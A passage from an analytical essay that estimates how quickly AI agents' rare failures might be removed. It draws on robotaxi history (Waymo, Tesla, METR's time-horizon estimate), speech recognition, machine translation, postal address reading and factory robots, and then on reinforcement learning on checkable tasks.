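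Tesla is at an earlier stage. Full Self-Driving, the system it sells to car owners, still requires an attentive human ready to take control (Anews' *Tesla aims to begin Cybercab deliveries to customers by years-end* (2026)). Its robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports that the service had covered nearly two million miles without monitors by the end of September 2026, eight times the total three months earlier. It also reports that by late October Texas had authorised 362 Model Y cars and 449 Cybercabs (two-seaters without steering wheels or pedals) to run driverless.

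Tesla's crash figures are hard to interpret. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) counts nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one per 55,000 miles with monitors on board, compared with one per 200,000 to 500,000 miles for human drivers. But robotaxi companies must report any physical contact, while human drivers don't report every minor collision. Infobae counts 797 federal crash reports for Waymo in six months. At about 50 million miles a quarter, that is roughly one per 125,000 miles, so Waymo also looks worse than human drivers on this measure. Comparing the two companies with each other is a bit fairer, and Tesla does worse even with a human ready to step in. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the Cybercab's first two months of service, but its crash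 rate can't be calculated without its mileage.

### What used up the years

Much of the early work was on perception. Dickmanns's car followed lane markings and tracked the vehicles around it, which is enough for a motorway but far too little for a junction with cyclists. Laser scanners, detailed maps and, after about 2012, neural networks that recognise objects in images solved most of the perception problem.

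Rare situations then became the main difficulty. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in early 2025 that something a driver might experience once in a lifetime happens to Waymo's fleet every week or every month. Waymo puts a lifetime of driving at about 850,000 miles, and its cars drive over four million miles a week, so a once-in-a-lifetime event should happen about five times a week. As the fleet grows, both the engineers and the public encounter more of these events. In a 2021 talk, Drago Anguelov, another Waymo engineer, said that getting machine learning to cope robustly with cases that have almost no examples was an open research problem. His team used rules written by experts to cover such cases.

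The need to prove safety slowed deployment further. Human drivers have a serious crash about once every five million miles on the streets Waymo uses, so a company has to drive many times that distance before its own record is good evidence of safety. It also has to avoid hurting people along the way, so it cannot simply let the cars fail on the road to find their faults.

Cost and geography account for much of what remains. Karpathy said in October 2025 that Waymo had few cars because they weren't economical. The many miles its cars drive empty in California must add to the cost. Each new city also has its own roads, weather, rules and depots. Tesla had once advertised a solution that would work anywhere, in contrast to Waymo's city-by-city approach. By July 2026 its executives were telling analysts that regulations differ from city to city, and its finance chief spoke of "different kinks"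 in operations as well as software.

Waymo is now expanding much faster, though. It added seven of its first ten cities in the year to March 2026 and was in 15 by September. In one week in October, it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). This pace would be hard to explain if every city had a largely separate list of rare failures, so most of what the cars learned in Phoenix and San Francisco must carry over.

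### Starting before the tail is closed

Two arrangements let companies carry passengers while their software still could not handle many rare situations. The first is a restricted service area. A company that keeps its cars off freeways, out of snow and away from unmapped streets avoids whole types of failure without solving them. It can also shrink the area again. After the flood incident, Waymo suspended service in San Antonio and restricted its cars during intense rain. It also took them off freeways while it worked on the construction-zone problem.

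The second is remote assistance. When a Waymo car can't tell which lane to take, it can stop and ask a person in an operations centre, who picks the lane or draws a path. Suppose a car meets situations it can't handle at a rate *u* per mile, and recognises a share *d* of them in time to stop and ask. If the remote worker always gets it right, the car does something wrong at a rate of

$$h = u\,(1-d).$$

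A car that meets a situation it can't handle once every 10,000 miles, and recognises this 99% of the time, goes wrong only once in a million miles. This adds two nines of reliability without any improvement in driving, but passengers occasionally have to wait and the company has to pay remote staff.

The method depends on *d*, which is likely to be lowest in situations the engineers never thought of. The software can also recognise a hazard and still respond wrongly. In the flood incident it detected the water and slowed down, but then drove in, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Stopping can itself be a failure when many cars do it at once. Halted robotaxis caused gridlock during San Francisco's power cuts in December 2025.

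Karpathy thinks remote staff make the cars look more autonomous than they are. "We haven't actually removed the person," he told Patel, only moved them out of sight. He admitted that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system, and his point depends on how much help its cars need. One remote worker per car would save little labour, whereas one per hundred cars would remove most of it. Tesla relies on its remote staff more heavily in one respect, because its operators can drive the car themselves, while those at other companies mostly advise the software. At least two of Tesla's crashes happened under remote control (Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026)).

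The launch of a driverless service is therefore a poor sign that the rare failures have been fixed. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020 because its cars could handle the easier streets of one area and could usually detect when they needed help. Six years later, it was still recalling cars over problems with flooded roads and closed freeway lanes.

### METR's estimate

In July 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which compares the speed of progress of Tesla's Full Self-Driving with that of AI systems in other fields. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a system completes in half of its attempts. For driving, METR counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

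The data came from the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that collects drives from owners through surveys and apps. METR dropped software versions with too few miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and turned distance into time by assuming 30 mph in the city and 60 mph on the highway. That gave the mean time between disengagements, *m*. If disengagements strike at a constant rate, the chance of driving for a time *t* without one is $e^{-t/m}$, which falls to one half at

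$$t_{50} = m \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,m.$$

A version that went 100 minutes between disengagements on average would have a horizon of 69 minutes.

On this measure, the horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months, while horizons for software, mathematics and science questions doubled every two to six months. If failures occur at a constant rate, doubling the horizon halves the failure rate per minute. Adding a nine, which means cutting that rate tenfold, would then take about five and a half years at Tesla's pace and 7 to 20 months at the pace of software and reasoning.

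METR's figure of 0.6 doublings a year amounts to less than one nine in five years, which is slower than the two or three nines Karpathy remembered. The two figures cover different periods, though, because owners only got the system towards the end of his time at Tesla.

METR also found no field, including driving, in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. If the Tesla data are representative, they support the view that the reliability gap is closing smoothly but very slowly, rather than persisting in a long tail. But there are good reasons to doubt that they are representative. Owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well, and METR considered Waymo probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed for the same calculation.

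More recent data are less encouraging for Tesla, though they measure crashes instead of disengagements. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, calculates from federal reports that crashes have grown faster than miles for both the supervised system and the robotaxis. Under Tesla's driver-assistance systems, crashes with an airbag deployed rose 186% off the highway and 160% on it in the first nine months of 2026. Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla, but he also notes that city driving, which is harder, grew from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's safety reports within a year. Part of the decline may therefore be due to harder driving, which also cut Waymo's disengagement distance in 2021. METR's method weighted city and highway driving equally for this reason, and a fair update of its estimate would need to do the same.

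### Does the comparison hold for agents?

Karpathy objected to saying that self-driving took a decade, because he doesn't think it is finished. He will consider it finished when people no longer need a driving licence. By that standard, the history so far gives only a lower limit on how long such a project takes. But the standard is demanding, and a company that wants to automate its returns desk doesn't need to meet anything comparable.

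Patel then raised the common objection that self-driving took so long because mistakes can kill. He said that a human driver makes a mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years (the two match only for someone who drives 57,000 miles a year), and that few coding jobs demand seven years without an error. Karpathy answered that serious software does, because the damage from a bad mistake there is "almost unbounded". Patel added, in Karpathy's favour, that agents work so fast that they would reach their seven-year mistake much sooner. A thousand copies running around the clock get through seven years of work in under three days. But the objection still holds for work that somebody can check or undo. Karpathy himself exempted casual programming, and a shop can reverse a wrong refund, unlike a collision.

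The next objection concerns common sense. Patel said that if a person by the road waves traffic to one side, a modern model has some idea what that means without special training. Putting an agent into a new line of work would then be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that models get so much without special training. The evidence since then is mixed. Waymo's rapid expansion to new cities suggests that the kind of task Patel described can go quickly. But a year after Patel gave his example, Waymo recalled its whole fleet partly over police hand signals, which suggests that understanding a gesture doesn't ensure acting on it correctly every time in traffic.

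A car also has to make decisions within a fraction of a second on its onboard computer. Patel guessed that this limits it to models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than language models have. An agent at a returns desk can use a far larger model and spend a minute on a hard case. Karpathy roughly agreed, adding only that serving knowledge work to everyone would need so much computing power that speed would matter there too. This objection may be the strongest because it directly concerns rare cases. An agent that meets something unfamiliar can stop, look things up and think again, while a car in moving traffic often can't.

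Capital cost is the objection that Karpathy conceded most fully. Copying a model costs little, while adding a robotaxi means buying a whole car. But capital cost explains less of the delay than one might think. In 2018 Jaguar agreed to supply Waymo with up to 20,000 cars and Chrysler with up to 62,000 minivans, yet Waymo had only about 2,000 vehicles in service seven years later. In October 2026 Tesla's head of vehicle engineering said that the Cybercab factory was "outpacing our deployments" (Teslarati's *Tesla has a Cybercab problem nobody saw coming* (2026)). Tesla's head of AI said the main obstacles were still technical and might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). Cheap copying would let agents spread faster once they are dependable, but it would not obviously make them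 dependable sooner.

Karpathy argued that agents face a harder problem than self-driving cars, because driving is only one of the thousands of tasks people do, and software alone has many more places where something can go wrong. The best reply also comes from Karpathy, who said that a narrow system may be harder to build than a general one because it isn't a by-product of work that developers are already doing at scale. Waymo needed driving data and driving engineers for every additional nine of reliability. An improvement to a general model reaches refunds, code and spreadsheets on the same day, but the experience with self-driving cars can't show whether it reduces rare failures as well as common ones.

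## Speech, translation, text recognition and factory robots

Speech recognition, translation and address reading offer better evidence than self-driving cars about how a general method affects rare failures. Engineers had worked on these problems for decades before neural networks gave them one method that worked for all three. Factory robots offer a contrast, because engineers made them reliable mostly by removing variety from the work.

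### Speech recognition

The standard measure here is the word error rate. A program compares the machine's transcript with a reference transcript and counts the words that the machine substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) and inserted (*I*). If the reference has *N* words,

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

For decades, the best-known speech recognition test was Switchboard, a collection of about 2,430 American phone conversations with more than 500 speakers, according to *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010). In each conversation, strangers discuss a set topic. The table's figures up to 2015 come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015). The test recordings changed between some of the years, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

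| Year | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| By 2022 | IBM | 4.3% |

The error rate fell by one nine, or tenfold, in about 27 years. The pace was about one nine every 39 years between 2000 and 2015, and about one every 12 years between 2015 and 2017.

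The Cambridge team credited its result in 2000 to "careful engineering". Around 2011, deep neural networks began to replace the older statistical models of speech sounds, and several groups soon reached 12% to 14% with systems much simpler than IBM's 2004 system. IBM reached 8.0% by training several kinds of network on about 2,000 hours of speech and combining them. Better language models, which use the surrounding words to choose between similar sounds, accounted for the last 1.3 points. The IBM team extrapolated from past progress and expected machines to match human accuracy within a decade.

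Microsoft claimed to have done it 17 months later, in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). To measure human accuracy, the researchers added the test recordings to a commercial transcription service's weekly workload without comment. The transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system got 5.8% and 11.0% wrong.

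IBM then ran its own comparison, reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). It used three transcribers and a fourth to check their work. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, while IBM's system had 5.5% and 10.3%. So Microsoft's system had matched ordinary professional transcribers but not careful ones. The IBM team also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, which helps explain why IBM's system did so much worse on CallHome.

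Much of the remaining error later turned out to come from the reference transcripts and the scoring. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct the transcripts and also fixed scoring problems, such as a script that expanded every "I'm" to "I am". IBM's record error rate fell from 4.3% to 2.3%. Two careful human transcription services scored 4.3% and 4.8% under the corrected rules, so on this test, at least, machines had passed people well within IBM's decade. Mistakes in the transcripts and scoring also explain part of the slowdown after 2017, since a better system can't remove them.

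Results for other speakers were much worse. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial systems on interviews and found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the systems produced useless transcripts, with at least half the words wrong, for over 20% of Black speakers' samples and under 2% of white speakers'.

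Such gaps have mostly persisted since then, even as models have grown. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings that the developers had not used for testing. In each set they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. It shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it widened again with the most recent releases. The worst setback came with a 2023 Meta system, whose error rate on one African accent was 65 percentage points higher than an earlier OpenAI model's.

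The Meta system was meant to cover more than 1,000 languages, so a customer who wanted good English transcripts would have kept the older model. And with only 16 systems, a real decline could fail to reach statistical significance. But Metzger and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the gap. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports took any account of accents, and developers who don't measure a type of failure may not notice when a new model makes it worse.

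Other recent tests show the same unevenness. The updated version of *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers 86 systems, and the best average error rate in March 2026 was 5.42% for short English clips and 7.32% for long recordings. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested call-centre conversations in 14 accents and found that several models' error rates differed by more than 10 points between their best and worst accents. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), error rates were 1.5 to 2 times higher for people speaking English as a second language, and background voices caused four to five times as much trouble as background music.

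Overlapping talk is harder still. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a set of office meetings recorded in 2005, the best systems still had error rates above roughly 20% when they also had to identify who was speaking. On a newer set of meetings, the best error rate was about 11%. But when the researchers had language models summarise the newer meetings, transcripts with error rates above 50% led to summaries roughly as good as those from the best transcripts. A general model working from the transcript can apparently repair many of the errors the speech system makes. This helps much more when someone wants the gist of a meeting than when a customer reads out an order number.

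Companies began using speech recognition before any of this happened. In 1992 AT&T began to automate operator-assisted calls with a system that recognized five phrases, such as "collect" and "calling card". Continuous dictation software went on sale in 1997, and in 2009 YouTube began to show automatic captions that nobody had checked.

### Machine translation

Translation errors can't be measured by simply counting wrong words, because a sentence can have many good translations. Researchers instead ask people to rate or rank translations, or count the word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. Neither method gives a decades-long series that anyone could convert into nines of reliability.

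In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences using six grammar rules and a 250-word vocabulary. One of the organisers suggested machine translation might be largely solved within three to five years. Twelve years later the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US government had set up to review the field, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. Even correcting the machine's output took slightly longer than translating from scratch. Most American funding then ended.

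Some systems were useful anyway. From 1970 the US Air Force used a program called SYSTRAN to get the gist of Russian technical texts, and in 1997 a free website made the same software available to the public. From 1977 a program called METEO translated Canadian weather bulletins from English into French. The bulletins had a small vocabulary and stock phrasing, and the program passed sentences it couldn't analyse to a human translator.

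These programs relied on dictionaries and rules that linguists wrote by hand, so each improvement covered a limited range of sentences. Around 1990, IBM researchers instead used the bilingual records of Canada's parliament to estimate how likely each English phrase was to correspond to each French one. Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006 and began replacing it with a neural network in late 2016. Google's researchers reported that the network made 60% fewer errors on average than the old system. This one change of method added about 0.4 nines across several language pairs at once. However, the human raters judged isolated, simple sentences.

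The best-known claim of parity had the same weakness. In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators on a standard set of Chinese news stories. It based this on raters who saw one sentence at a time and scored the two about equally. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, repeated the comparison with both single sentences and whole documents, and found that raters preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents.

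Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a system that translates each sentence separately may call the same minister "he" in one line and "she" in the next. Both sentences are good English, and a rater who sees only one of them can't detect the mistake. Läubli and colleagues write that such errors become decisive once translation is good enough within the sentence. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) cites a reassessment of further claims, from a 2019 competition, that systems had achieved superhuman performance.

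Professional translators now often correct a machine's draft, a practice called post-editing. An international standard, ISO 18587, has set requirements for it since 2017. ALPAC's finding about cost has therefore reversed for many kinds of text, though a person still reads every line of a contract or a medical leaflet. Companies publish unedited translations mostly where mistakes do little harm, as in customer reviews. Post-editing saves less labour than it might, because errors in a fluent translation are hard to spot and the editor has to check all of it, just as a supervisor has to check all the work of a refund agent that is 90% reliable.

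### Reading addresses

Postal machines have an advantage because they can usually detect their own failures. In 1965, the US Post Office began using a machine in Detroit that read typed addresses. In the 1990s, its successor, the US Postal Service (USPS), still had machines that could read fewer than half of the addresses they processed, according to USPS (2024).

People handled the rest. According to USPS's *Postal Operations*, when the software can't work out an address, it sends an image of the envelope to a remote encoding centre. A worker there types the missing information, often with only a few keystrokes because the software has read part of the address. The centre sends back a barcode, and the letter continues through the sorting machines.

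The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994, and USPS expected it to run for ten years. Within three years USPS had 55 centres, and their workers processed 19 billion images in 1997, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind*.

Handwriting was the main problem. Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999) reports that the remote computer readers sorted 2% of hand-addressed mail in 1997 and about 53% by July 1999. Part of the increase came from software that Lockheed Martin developed with the State University of New York, which quickly raised the rate to 23% when USPS introduced it nationally in 1997 (Mailing Systems Technology). The share that the machines could not read fell only from 98% to 47%, a gain of about a third of a nine.

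Better recognition of letter shapes was only part of the solution. An address reader that USPS introduced in 1997 also searched a directory, according to SRI's *Postal address recognition*. If a scrawl could be read as "Maple" or "Marble" and the town has only a Maple Street, the machine can use the directory to choose "Maple". One list of valid addresses can resolve a vast number of different scrawls, much as a language model resolves ambiguous sounds in speech recognition.

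By 2024 the machines could read about 99% of addresses, and only the Salt Lake City centre was still open. It had more than 730 employees and received about 2.3 million images a day, about one twenty-third of the daily number in 1997. That is a reduction of roughly 1.4 nines in 27 years, partly because people wrote fewer letters by hand. In some places, machines may read slightly less than 99% of addresses. At the Salt Lake City postal plant, people had to read about 75,000 of three million letters a day, or 2.5%, according to Postal Times' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting*.

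The centre that USPS expected to close after ten years was thus still running after thirty. But the long tail did little to delay the benefits. Sorting 1,000 letters by hand cost more than $55, compared with about $5 by machine, according to WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually*. Each letter that a machine could read therefore saved about five cents, regardless of how many it couldn't read. The share of addresses read doesn't measure how often a machine misreads an address and sends a letter to the wrong town, which is a separate kind of failure.

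### Factory robots

In 1961 General Motors installed the first industrial robot, Unimate, in New Jersey to lift hot metal castings out of a machine. It repeated stored movements and did not need to recognise anything. Robots that weld or paint cars still work mostly this way, inside fenced cells where fixtures hold each part in the same position. Manufacturers commonly quote tens of thousands of hours between breakdowns. Since 2001 the Japanese company Fanuc has run a factory where robots build other robots unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time.

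Engineers got this reliability by reducing the number of things that could go wrong. If the part always arrives the same way up, the robot never has to handle an upside-down one.

A warehouse can't do this with millions of different products. The natural measure of error there is the share of picks that fail. The winning robot in Amazon's 2015 picking contest managed about 30 items an hour. The 2016 winner picked about 100 an hour and failed in about one attempt in six, while a person could pick about 400. In 2019 researchers at Berkeley reported that a robot trained with deep learning cleared bins of unfamiliar objects at over 300 picks an hour, with more than 95% success. The tests differed, but this is fast progress in four years. In 2025 Amazon said its newest picking robot could handle about three quarters of the item types in its warehouses and would request a person's help with the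 rest.

Tesla learned about the same limits at great expense. It planned to use robots for the Model 3's final assembly, where workers fit seats, wiring and trim, and expected this to cut costs (Gardner Web, *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*). Elon Musk argued that people on the production line would slow it to "people speed" (BGR). In April 2018, after months of missed targets, he admitted that the company had relied too heavily on robots and began bringing people back (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*). Tesla also removed what Musk called a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" (Business Standard).

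One of the machines picked up mats of fibreglass fluff and laid them on battery packs. Musk told investors that human hands were far better at this, and that Tesla eventually found it didn't need the mats. Soft materials are hard for robots to handle because they take a different shape every time. A production line also stops when any of its stations does, so errors compound across the line as they do across the steps of an agent's task. Still, Tesla was a young carmaker trying to automate everything at once, and it kept its welding robots. Its retreat is better evidence of the risks of rushing automation than of how long the remaining problems would take to solve.

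### The four compared

In the table, a system counts as unattended when nobody checks each result before someone relies on it. The dates depend heavily on this definition and on how much error users accept.

| Field | From first useful system to unattended use | Shape of the decline in failures | Did a general method remove many failure types at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | No delay for five set phrases (1992). About 12 years for free speech, if rough captions count (1997 to 2009) | Stepped: slow in the 2000s, then fast with neural networks | Yes for standard accents, unreliably for others |
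| Translation | 27 years for the gist of a text (1970 to 1997). Not yet for most contracts | Stepped, with each change of method | Yes within sentences, less so across them |
| Postal addresses | About 99% of addresses after 59 years (1965 to 2024). People still read the rest | Stepped for handwriting in the late 1990s, too few figures since | Partly, through directories and better recognition software |
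| Factory robots | 40 years in fixed cells (1961 to 2001). Not yet for all varied objects | Unclear in fixed cells, fast for picking since 2015 | No in fixed cells, where engineers removed the variety. Yes for picking, in part |

The pattern gives some support to the view that the gaps close quickly. Neural networks removed many types of failure together, and in speech they did so after years of slow progress, so an extrapolation from the 2000s would have been far too pessimistic. But the steps were smaller than their reputation suggests. Error on Switchboard fell from 15.2% to 5.5% between 2004 and 2017, a gain of about 0.44 nines, and Google's switch to neural translation added about 0.4. An agent that needs two more nines would need about five such steps. That might take decades at the old rate of roughly one per decade, or a couple of years if every new generation of models brings one.

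The steps also helped least with cases that developers weren't measuring, such as unusual accents and errors that only show up across a whole document. So a general method can leave part of the tail in place even while the headline error rate falls quickly.

### Which precedents to choose

The choice of historical precedents can determine the conclusion drawn from them. Self-driving cars, ALPAC and Tesla's robots come to mind easily because famous people made confident promises and then publicly missed them. Few people remember AT&T's five-phrase speech recognition or the machine translation of Canada's weather bulletins, which worked well enough that there was little to write about. A list of precedents drawn from memory will therefore contain too many delays.

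The evidence is also biased in the other direction, making automation look more certain to succeed eventually than it is. All four fields here survived long enough for people to keep measuring them, while projects that companies quietly abandoned leave few records.

The measured time to close a gap depends as much on the starting date as on the field. Bell Labs built a machine that recognised spoken digits in 1952, 64 years before Microsoft claimed parity in speech recognition. Counted from the arrival of deep neural networks in about 2011, the wait was five years. People who think today's agents already have the right basic method will prefer the five-year figure, while those who expect agents to need another breakthrough will prefer the 64-year one, and the history of speech recognition doesn't show who is right.

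The four histories are also not independent. Speech, translation and robotic picking all improved when deep learning arrived, so they are closer to one piece of evidence about general methods than three. A fairer test would list every task companies tried to automate in a given year, such as 1990, before looking at how each turned out.

Without such a list, the best precedent is probably the one whose working conditions most resemble those of the job in question. For the returns desk, the relevant conditions are whether the agent can detect cases it can't handle and how much it costs to pass the customer to a clerk. If it usually can and the cost is small, the shop is more like the post office, which automated most of its reading decades before it could automate all of it, than like a robotaxi company. If the agent's mistakes look as convincing as its successes, the shop is more like a translation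 agency, and someone has to keep checking everything the agent produces.

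## How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks removes failures, and where it stops

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the main reason to expect agents to overcome their failures faster than robotaxis or address readers did. If a program can score the model's attempts at a task, a developer can run millions of them without paying anyone to read them. RL works well on fairly common failures, but it becomes much less effective as they get rarer.

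### One training cycle

To train the refund agent this way, a developer needs a simulated shop, a simulated customer and a program that compares the final database with the correct result. The agent attempts the same refund 16 times, and the attempts differ because its choices are partly random. Suppose four attempts end with the correct database and score 1, while the other twelve score 0.

A popular method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If $r_i$ is the score of attempt *i*, $\bar r$ the group's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the attempt's advantage is

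$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The update makes the words and tool calls in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. The updated agent then attempts the next batch of tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 such cycles of 512 problems each, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts in a fairly modest academic experiment.

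Every step of an attempt gets the same credit. An agent that verified the customer correctly and then refunded the wrong card becomes slightly less likely to verify customers. This error mostly averages out because successful attempts also include verification, but it wastes effort. Scoring some intermediate steps reduces the waste. In experiments by He, Chen and colleagues (*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), it helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times more attempts per task.

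### From sometimes to nearly always

An agent that gets a type of refund right 25% of the time will succeed at least once in 99% of groups of 16 attempts (its pass@16), so RL nearly always has a success to learn from. If training makes the successful behaviour the default, the agent's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises towards the old pass@16. If it reached 99%, the agent's chance of getting eight such refunds right in a row would rise from almost zero to 92%. RL can therefore make an agent much more reliable without teaching it anything it couldn't already do occasionally.

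Researchers dispute whether RL does more than this. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, concluded that RL-trained models reason in ways their starting models already could. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but with enough attempts, the starting models solved some problems that the trained models no longer could.

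Cheng and colleagues found this pattern most often in mathematics, where pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a task their Qwen model rarely solved at first, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also found that the average number of different strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

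Agents may gain more from reinforcement learning than models that only reason. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the original model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts each, and the RL-trained model solved 81. A version trained on the same data to imitate expert searches solved 73. On mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, the original and the RL-trained model both solved 84.

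That is weak evidence for new abilities. The trained agent solved five new questions and no longer solved one, which could easily happen by chance, and a model that solves a question 1% of the time has about an even chance of failing it in all 64 attempts. The gap between RL and imitation is more convincing, since RL solved nine questions that imitation missed, while imitation solved only one that RL missed.

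For reliability, whether training might remove strategies matters more than whether it adds new ones. Suppose an agent can handle 999 refunds in 1,000 by looking up the order number, but the last customer has two orders under one number, so the agent has to search by email address. Training on ordinary refunds rewards looking up the number every time. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, training can suppress every strategy that works for an unusual task if the training tasks consistently favour other strategies. The average success rate then rises while the agent fails more often on the unusual task.

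### Small gains per step

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) turn the familiar worry about compounding errors around. Setting $p^n$, the chance of getting *n* steps right in a row, equal to a success rate *s* gives a longest task of

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. At a success rate of 50%, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can manage 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage 693. A benchmark of short tasks shows a gain of less than one percentage point, while the tasks the agent can complete become ten times longer.

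That gain is a full nine of reliability, though, meaning a tenfold cut in the failure rate, and we can't tell from the formula how hard it was to achieve. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the task length an agent can handle corresponds to halving its failure rate per step, as in METR's driving estimate. The regular doubling of METR's time horizons for software would then mean that the reliability gap is closing smoothly.

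To test execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words and asked them to keep a running total as they received new words. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but when they couldn't reason before answering, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Errors became more frequent as the task went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Inserting false totals into the history lowered later accuracy, and using a larger model didn't eliminate this effect.

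Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. At the paper's usual threshold of 50% success, 2,100 steps would mean about one error in 3,000 steps. Developers use RL to train models to reason, so this is a good example of one change in training removing failures throughout a task. But adding up numbers is very uniform work, and an agent that handles refunds has more ways to go wrong because its steps can differ from one another.

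### More environments

Optimists also expect training to cover a wider range of situations. For example, Meta increased both the computing power for coding tasks and the variety of training environments for its Muse Spark 1.2 model, according to the announcement quoted in Willison (2026), *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*. An environment here is a simulated workplace with its own tools, data and rules, such as one shop's refund system.

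He and colleagues measured what this variety is worth. They trained small models while varying the number of environments, the number of tasks or the number of attempts per task, and fitted the curve

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty,$$

where *D* is the quantity they varied and $L_\infty$ is the part that more of it can't remove. *L* is minus the logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate when failures are rare. If the curve held that far, cutting the removable part tenfold would take $10^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data. The table uses their exponents for mathematics and code.

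| What the developer adds | Exponent $\alpha$ | Increase needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 275 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 7,000 times |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 1.2 billion times |

He and colleagues varied each quantity over a 32-fold range and are more confident in the order of the exponents than in their values, so the last column is only a rough guide. The order held in all 21 combinations of model, method and subject they tried. The order matters in practice because two runs with the same amount of computing differed by 14 percentage points in success depending on how they divided it. With few environments, adding tasks barely helped. New content inside an existing environment, such as another set of orders in the same shop, had an exponent of 0.07, compared with 0.44 for new worlds such as an unfamiliar app or website.

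The figure for environments falls between those for the refund model's two long tails, which needed 100 and 1,000 times as much experience for each nine. As in that model, the shape of the decline over time depends on how fast the supply grows. The removable part would fall tenfold every 2.4 years if developers built ten times as many environments each year, and about every eight years if they only doubled the number.

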